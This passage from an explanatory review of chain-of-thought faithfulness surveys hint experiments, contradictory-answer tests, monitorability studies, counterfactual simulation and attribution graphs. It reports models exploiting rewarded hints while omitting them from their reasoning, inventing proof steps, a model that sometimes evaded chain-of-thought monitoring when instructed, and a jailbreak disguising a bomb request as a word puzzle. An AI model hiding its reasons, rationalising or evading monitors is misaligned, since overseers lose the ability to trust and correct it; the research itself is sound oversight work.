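In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a hint indicates that fish increases the risk of cancer, and the model argues at length for fish as the answer without mentioning the hint. Someone reading the explanations could easily miss this failure, but anyone who checked the answers against a textbook would notice it at once.

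Anthropic acknowledges that these were contrived multiple-choice tests with few types of hint. Another important limitation is that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without reasoning in writing.

### Why the measured rates disagree

Other researchers have measured much higher rates for R1. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions and found rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

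Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer.

| Classifier | All cases | Hints from a professor | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| The same patterns, then three language models for cases with no match | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
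| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

The text patterns detect mentions of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning depends on it. For example, a model might mention that a professor favours C, then work through the question and conclude that C is right on the merits, without presenting the professor's view as a reason. For the professor hints, the combined method counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases.

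These two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, hardly more than the about 53.7% expected if they had assigned their labels at random at the same overall rates. The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's 39% for R1 and Young's 74.8% came from different prompts, model versions and classifiers, so the difference doesn't show that R1 improved or that either study made a mistake. The basic finding still holds when the classifier changes, because even the most lenient one found no acknowledgement of the hint in 17% of cases.

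Which standard is better depends on what the overseer needs. A loan officer who wants the reason for a refusal needs to know what the decision depended on. An investigator looking for applications that a stray comment in the file might have affected could start with any whose stated reasoning mentions the comment.

Whether people can detect a hint's influence also depends on which text they can read. Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer, and some companies hide the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words associated with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These figures are rough because some search words, such as "source" and "pattern", can occur without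 referring to a hint. Still, a loan officer who sees only the final answer could miss an influence that the chain of thought would have revealed.

### Contradictory answers without hints

People rarely put misleading hints in their questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem using ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", along with similar comparisons of dates, lengths and locations. They removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could be correct.

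In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example shown, the stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is not. When the researchers reversed the question, making yes the correct answer, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time the stated reason was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might well accept it.

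The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and this tendency had to lead to the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. Random mistakes would rarely meet all these conditions.

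GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of the 15 models, 13.49%. R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, 0.04% (two pairs), with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens. Its rate rose slightly when the limit was 64,000 tokens. The researchers found that under the lower limit it had often declined to answer for lack of information, but under the higher limit it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so small differences among the best models may not mean much.

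Many of the unfaithful pairs could have an innocent explanation, which is that rewording a question changes the facts the model recalls. Models often gave different facts in the two versions, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, a model changed its argument without this kind of factual inconsistency. Probes could also partly detect the bias in the model's activations before it began to reason. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their evidence of rationalization as preliminary.

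They also studied six models' correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger *n*. The answer was right, but the model hadn't proved it. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it classified the step as invalid.

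Someone who graded only the answers would give the model full marks here, but a mathematician who read the reasoning would find the gap. For the geography questions, reading the reasoning may not reveal the problem, because each argument can look fine until someone asks the reversed question. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore define unfaithfulness for a pair of questions rather than a single text. They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting bad outputs than for certifying good ones.

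### Whether the model uses its reasoning text

A hint experiment tests whether the stated reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning affects the answer at all, since a model might settle on an answer immediately and then write reasoning that has no effect on it. They took a large language model's chains of thought on eight multiple-choice tasks, altered them in four ways, and asked for the answer again.

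| Change to the text | Purpose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut it off after each sentence | See whether the answer was already settled | Varied greatly between tasks |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | See whether the model follows its own text | Varied in much the same way |
| Paraphrase it | See whether the exact wording carries extra information | Similar accuracy |
| Replace it with dots | See whether extra computation alone improves the answer | No gain in accuracy |

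In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, and the model used the false figure to calculate 6%. Because 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, which shows that its answer depended on the written reasoning.

The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, compared with more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning text, perhaps because they could already answer without it.

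Whether a model uses its written reasoning is separate from whether that text describes its reasons correctly and completely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this difference to argue that the hint experiment is too strict. It takes cases that failed the hint test and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it even though it didn't mention the hint. This is a fair argument that the text is part of the cause, but a reader still couldn't learn about the hint from the text.

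Researchers have since applied similar tests to individual reasoning steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step at a time to find where in the chain the steps most influence the answer. Young puts this peak 70–85% of the way through, after which the steps have less and less effect.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the earlier steps that each reasoning step logically depends on with those that influence the model when it writes that step. If the fifth step follows from the second and third, any influence from the first and fourth counts as unfaithful. When a larger share of the influence on the final answer was unfaithful, the model's predictions were consistently more uncertain, but the relationship between that share and correctness was weak or inconsistent. So a loan officer might not be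 able to judge whether a refusal was right, even with a good measurement of faithfulness.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders on five fairly small models to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Ablating these shared features made the answer much less likely, while ablating the same number of other active features had almost no effect. Some of the important features had no counterpart in the words of the chain of thought.

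### When the text is informative despite omissions

METR replied to the hint experiments by questioning whether complete faithfulness is necessary. It compared the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" immediately, without writing it down, but if it has to work out what the hint means, that work should appear on the scratchpad.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in a software log that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR asked each model to decode the clues without any written reasoning, and classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model succeeded 1% of the time or less. Every model could immediately decode the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic. METR then attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The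 answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

In 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model had decoded it. A model passed this test if it wrote out the calculation, even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. Under Anthropic's stricter standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on difficult clues.

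METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the reasoning whether a model had solved the problem or used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It still detected about 99% of the runs that used the easiest clues, which the models often failed to mention.

These figures may not hold in normal use. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise. The runs with and without clues also came from different kinds of prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. False alarms would also outnumber real cases if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, a detector with the same accuracy would flag about 99 of them and 376 of the others, so about one in five flagged runs would be a real case.

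METR's argument is strongest for behaviour that takes several steps of planning, such as writing complicated code to exploit a scoring system. METR says the argument may not apply to simpler behaviour, such as flattering the user or taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV. Much of what can go wrong in lending is similarly simple. For example, a model can mark down applicants from one postcode without using a scratchpad.

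### Reading one chain of thought or many

Omissions are a bigger problem for explaining one output than for finding a failure mode. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions an improper influence in a quarter of the outputs it affects, about the rate Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who reads the reasoning for one affected output has a 75% chance of finding no mention of the influence. If they read ten, that chance falls to about 6% (0.75¹⁰). If the reasoning mentioned the influence in only 2% of affected outputs, the chance of finding no mention would be 82% after reading ten and 13% after reading a hundred.

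This calculation assumes that the omissions are independent, which may not be true. Under Young's strictest classifier, models acknowledged hints from grading code 78% of the time but hints to stay consistent with an earlier answer only 36%. If a model's reasoning never mentions an influence, as with the biasing features in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, reading more of it won't reveal that influence.

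Counting mentions also gives a poor estimate of how common a failure is. At a mention rate of one in four, the count would be a quarter of the true number, and a mention doesn't prove that the influence mattered in that case. An investigator who noticed several references to postcodes in the lender's model would still have to change the postcodes and run the applications again. The hint and contradiction experiments worked in the same way, by comparing answers to altered questions. Reading the text told the researchers what the model had left out or how its argument had changed. (Whether a model's explanations help people predict its other outputs is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

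### Reasoning outside readable text

Every language model does some computation that nobody can read, because it has to calculate each word before writing it. Oversight depends on how much a model can work out before it needs to write something down. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a technique in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that would make the model reveal less of its thinking.

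Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on one anonymous source, who called the technique "recurrent depth". A recurrent-depth model passes its activations through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before producing the next word. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in its activations instead of in readable language.

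OpenAI disputes the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do fairly little in one step, so this suggests Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But as Hashim points out, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it does.

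There is better evidence that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, because OpenAI reported this itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests indicated that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

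Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". One cause he gave is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, but it tries not to train on the reasoning itself in case models learn to leave things out. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without writing any reasoning down. He didn't mention recurrence as a cause.

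This last change affects METR's result, which holds only for tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning. A clue that required a chain of thought in 2025 might not require one for a newer model, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each release. OpenAI concluded from its results on Astra that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

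## Experiments on predicting a model from its explanations

In the hint experiments, researchers check whether an explanation mentions a cause they added. They can also check whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other outputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, an observer sees an input, the model's output and a counterfactual input, and predicts the model's output for the counterfactual input. Observers do this with and without an explanation of the original output, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped.

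For example, a loan officer might know that the lender's model rejected the translator's application, and have to predict its decision on the same application with three more years of employment. If the explanation gives length of employment as the main reason, the officer might predict an approval, and running the model would show whether the prediction was right. The explanation is scored on outputs other than the one it explains, so the test measures how much it reveals about the rest of the model's behaviour.

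### Early tests

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were LIME's scores, a rule that makes the output very likely (the Anchor method), a series of edits that would reverse the output, a similar case, and a combination of the other four.

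Observers can often predict a good model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves. Someone who knew the lender's rules and assumed the model followed them would predict 95% of its decisions correctly but miss all 500 errors. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs, half of which the model had classified wrongly. They also altered the inputs so that the model's output changed half the time, so always predicting "no change" would do no better than chance.

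Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for altered inputs. Showing them similar cases raised this by 9.5 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain in the counterfactual test. LIME improved predictions about income by 11 points when Hase and Bansal pooled the results with those from a forward simulation test, but no method clearly helped with film reviews. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so two successes are weak evidence. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed moderate benefits. Hase and Bansal found no sign that students predicted better with the explanations they rated highly.

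In one failure, the students needed to know which words were *necessary* for the model's rating, but the explanations didn't tell them. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the altered version, which began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events", as negative. According to Anchor, the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive rating. Even if this was true, it didn't help once the word was gone, because other words might also have been sufficient. LIME gave small weights to all three words that changed. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after the students had read the explanations.

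*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human observer with GPT-4 to test explanations on a much larger scale. The benchmark's yes/no questions cover 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. GPT-4 read ten questions with the model's answers, then predicted how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question built from the same template. The new questions often contained phrases that weren't in the examples. Most had no objectively correct answer, so an explanation couldn't help just by teaching GPT-4 about the subject.

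Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation, including the models' own rationales and Integrated Gradients, on two small language models. GPT-4's predictions of the first model had an average error of 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them, where zero is perfect. For the second model, the average error was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. Ten human observers, who worked on a subset of the questions, didn't clearly benefit overall either.

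To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. A rough description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of a simple model, which suggests that the four methods had not produced one.

### Normalised simulatability gain

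Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most positive results, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested the self-explanations of 18 language models current in January 2026 on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

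For the first six subjects, each counterfactual input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Five other language models acted as observers and were told to predict the model's answer even if they disagreed with it.

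Observers who already predict well have less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. In 1,000 predictions, the observers would make 200 mistakes instead of 300. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

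All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows five of the models. The last column is each model's own accuracy on the six datasets with known answers.

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanations | With explanations | Normalised gain | Model's own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 67.2% |
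| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 48.8% |

Even with the best explanations, observers got nearly one prediction in five wrong. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with the 36% they measured. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

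The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations made predictions worse for some models (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%). A separate test on questions about social stereotypes gave gains of 9.4% and 2.9% for the two models tried, so an overseer worried about discrimination would have the least reason to rely on self-explanations.

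### Self-knowledge or a plausible story

An explanation might help observers predict a model because it describes how the model decided, or because any sensible account of one answer makes the next answer easier to guess. Mayne and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving the observers explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer.

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the main reason, while Sonnet cited low pay and a junior position for someone of her age and education. The counterfactual employee had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they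 had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

On average, though, models' own explanations were only slightly more useful than those of other models. The leading GPT-5 models had a normalised gain of 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. Across the five model families, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. It was statistically reliable and held even when the other model was stronger, so Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from outside the family produced 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't depend on anything that only the model could know.

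Explanations helped partly because they reduced the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When a model's answer had stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one.

Explanations that help people predict a model can also be unfaithful. If the lender's model decides by postcode but its explanations cite income, an officer who believes them will still predict many decisions correctly, as long as poorer applicants mostly live in the postcodes that the model scores lower. Testing with realistic counterfactual inputs makes the unfaithfulness harder to notice, because features that are correlated in the population tend to change together in those inputs.

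### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and about 6% to 9% for the larger commercial models they list. These rates may overstate the harm, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation.

GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation in a moral dilemma. A car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after citing a similar principle. In both versions the models chose the option that killed the men, so gender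 may have mattered more than the stated principle. But each model answered each version only once, and a single pair can't show how often this happens.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. Its prediction changed for a black, divorced woman with the same job, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed at once, we can't tell from this pair which one mattered.

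Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models systematically hide such influences, as a single pair could suggest. They compared how often explanations misled every observer when a given feature changed and when it didn't. For income, changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference to the rate, while changes in education and occupation raised it. For breast cancer, changes in radiation therapy also raised it. This suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts. The result is useful to someone looking for failure modes, and it required thousands of pairs rather than a closer reading of any one explanation.

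### The vanishing-signal argument

Mayne and colleagues argue that tests that look for errors become less informative as models improve. A hint experiment can measure faithfulness only in cases where the hint changed the answer. Suppose a hint changes 300 of 1,000 answers for one model and 3 for its successor. Researchers can't estimate a faithfulness rate from three cases, even if the new model's explanations are no more faithful than the old one's. Searches for contradictory answers or invalid reasoning steps have the same problem. By contrast, a change in a patient's symptoms should affect even a perfect model's diagnosis, so there will always be changes in its answers to predict. They also quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

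This is a good reason to add counterfactual simulation, but not to drop the other tests. A hint experiment tests for a particular improper influence, whereas the average gain in prediction accuracy over thousands of questions could be high even if the model relies on postcodes and never mentions them.

Counterfactual simulation may also become less informative as the *observers* improve. The weakest of the five, Qwen 3 32B, rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, while the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the formula above, these are normalised gains of 34% and 23%. If future observers can predict nearly everything unaided, explanations can add little, and the normalised gain will be unstable because it is divided by the small share of predictions that observers get wrong without explanations.

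### People and model judges

An explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested language models and people on general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and compared chains of thought with post-hoc explanations.

| Observer | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from post-hoc explanation |
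| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model judge | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| Stronger model judge | 0.149 | 0.156 |

These are gains in accuracy before normalising, so 0.30 means 30 percentage points. Hong and Roth also recorded how often the judges guessed at all, and some of the gain may come from judges guessing more often once they had an explanation.

The 28 human participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would consider police work dangerous. For a loan officer, extra confidence without extra accuracy could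 be worse than no explanation. The model judges were also poor substitutes for people, matching the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time.

The results depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions, which they did partly with language models and partly by following a rule. Explanations usually helped the weaker judge most when a key term had been replaced with a related one. For the stronger judge, they were among the most helpful when a quantifier had been changed, such as "all" to "some". They could add little for the stronger judge when the questions included extra background facts, because it already predicted 62.7% of those answers without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. A single figure for how useful explanations are therefore means little without a description of the test questions.

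Whether chains of thought or post-hoc explanations help more depends on the task. Hong and Roth found no clear difference between them. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for users were more useful than chains of thought, which were over five times as long. But in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found the opposite on questions about short passages of text, where chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points and post-hoc explanations by only 3 to 4.

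In this later experiment, the counterfactual input was a different question about the same passage. A chain of thought from any model could help by pointing out facts in the passage. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain fell only from 24.0 to 18.2 points. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the task that also helped predict other models' answers.

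### Inputs further from the original

Explanations became less useful as the counterfactual inputs differed more from the originals. The normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell each time Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features, from one to three and then to five.

Counting changed features is only one way to measure distance. Raising a loan request from 5,000 to 200,000 changes a single feature but would turn a refusal into an approval under the lax lending model, which approves every loan above 100,000. Counterfactual simulation would reveal that an explanation omitted this rule, but only if the test included large loans. As with any test, someone still has to decide which inputs to try.

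The ALMANACS questions are harder in this respect because they include unfamiliar phrases, and explanations didn't reliably help on them. But those results come from two small models from 2023, so current models might do better.

### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

Someone can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is wrong. A loan officer who predicts a refusal, for example, has predicted an error only if they also know that the applicant qualifies. Gemma 3 4B's explanations had the highest normalised gain of the 18 models, but it answered only 52.6% of the yes/no questions correctly. The models' stated confidence was no better a guide to their errors. Explanations with high-confidence answers raised observers' accuracy at predicting the model by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for low-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers were correct 57% of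 the time, and the low-confidence ones, which were rare, were correct 68% of the time.

Tests can also give observers credit for predicting errors without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as observers and predict the outputs of text classifiers on a set of inputs, half of which the classifiers had labelled correctly. An observer that always chose the correct label would score 50%. The observers were given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifiers' behaviour. They still scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. Perhaps the same texts were difficult for both kinds of model.

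Explanations changed few of the observers' predictions, and the clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly solved the classification task themselves. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" was meant to prevent this, but it rewarded explanations that simply revealed which label stood for which category. They recommend including more of the model's errors in such tests, so that observers have to learn what is specific to the model. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations.

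Explanations could instead state directly when a model will go wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training language models to give explanations that help an observer predict their behaviour, including when they will refuse a request or misbehave. In its example, a model explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a bad policy, but an accurate statement of it would be valuable to an overseer, who could infer that the model will refuse a harmless question about bomb disposal and answer a dangerous one that avoids the word. Such an explanation would also describe a failure mode, though not how often it occurs.

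The most direct test on errors so far has been discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviours and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five observers that ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before further training, explanations from a small and a large Qwen model didn't improve the observers' predictions. After training, the explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The paper suggests that Mayne and colleagues may have found larger benefits because they studied classifications of structured records, where an explanation can refer to a short list of known features.

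## Experiments on internal mechanisms and model errors

In most of the prediction experiments, the explanation was text that a model wrote about itself. Mechanistic interpretability uses the model's activations and weights, so it may detect an influence that is missing from that text. Researchers use it to explain single outputs and to study errors that recur across many inputs, but a method that does well at one can do badly at the other.

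### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at one word of its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of internal steps that lead from one prompt to one output.

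A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers build a more interpretable copy of the model.

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using a very large number of features, few of them active at once. The one for Haiku had up to 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation.
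2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and run the copy on the chosen prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they add *error nodes*, which supply whatever difference remains. They also hold attention at the values it had in the original model. With these corrections, the copy's output for this prompt matches the original's exactly.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is *aₛ* × *w*, where *aₛ* is how strongly *s* is active and *w* is the strength of the connection. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
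4. They remove the parts that matter least, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Then they label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
5. They inhibit or activate some of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the copy could produce the right output by a different mechanism than the model's. The corrections in the second step apply to only one prompt, so an attribution graph explains a single output, even though it describes the model's internal computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. LIME's linear formula has the same limitation.

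Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The attribution graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

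Attribution graphs can sometimes expose an unfaithful chain of thought. In one test, the user suggested an answer to a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. The graph indicated that Haiku had worked backwards from the suggestion and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. A hint experiment would need a second run without the suggestion to detect this.

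Experiments on internal mechanisms can also explain an error. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a well-known one that he didn't write. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and known answers inhibit them. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, although Haiku apparently hadn't learned which papers he wrote. When the researchers inhibited these "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer, as it did without intervention for a less famous researcher.

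This explanation suggests a failure mode in which the model invents facts when it recognizes a person's name but knows little else about them. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask the model about many people of varying fame and count the invented facts.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, an investigator can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. If the same success rate applied to the lender's model, an investigator who traced all 160 errors on self-employed applicants would understand about 40.

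The graphs show only active features, so they may not explain errors caused by a missing step. In one test, a user disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as a word puzzle, and Haiku began to answer before stopping itself. The graph showed how Haiku produced the words, but not why the features for refusing had stayed inactive. The researchers had to search for those features separately. They found that activating a feature for *making* a bomb as soon as Haiku had worked out the word might make it refuse at once.

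The original graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why the model moved it. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover attention. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits. They think it would probably miss important computations, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

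Ameisen and colleagues also tested a copy of a smaller, 18-layer model without the corrections for each prompt. The copy chose the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. But they had selected only cases where the original predicted the correct word, so this figure doesn't measure how well the copy reproduces mistakes.

### Circuits that leave out a model's errors

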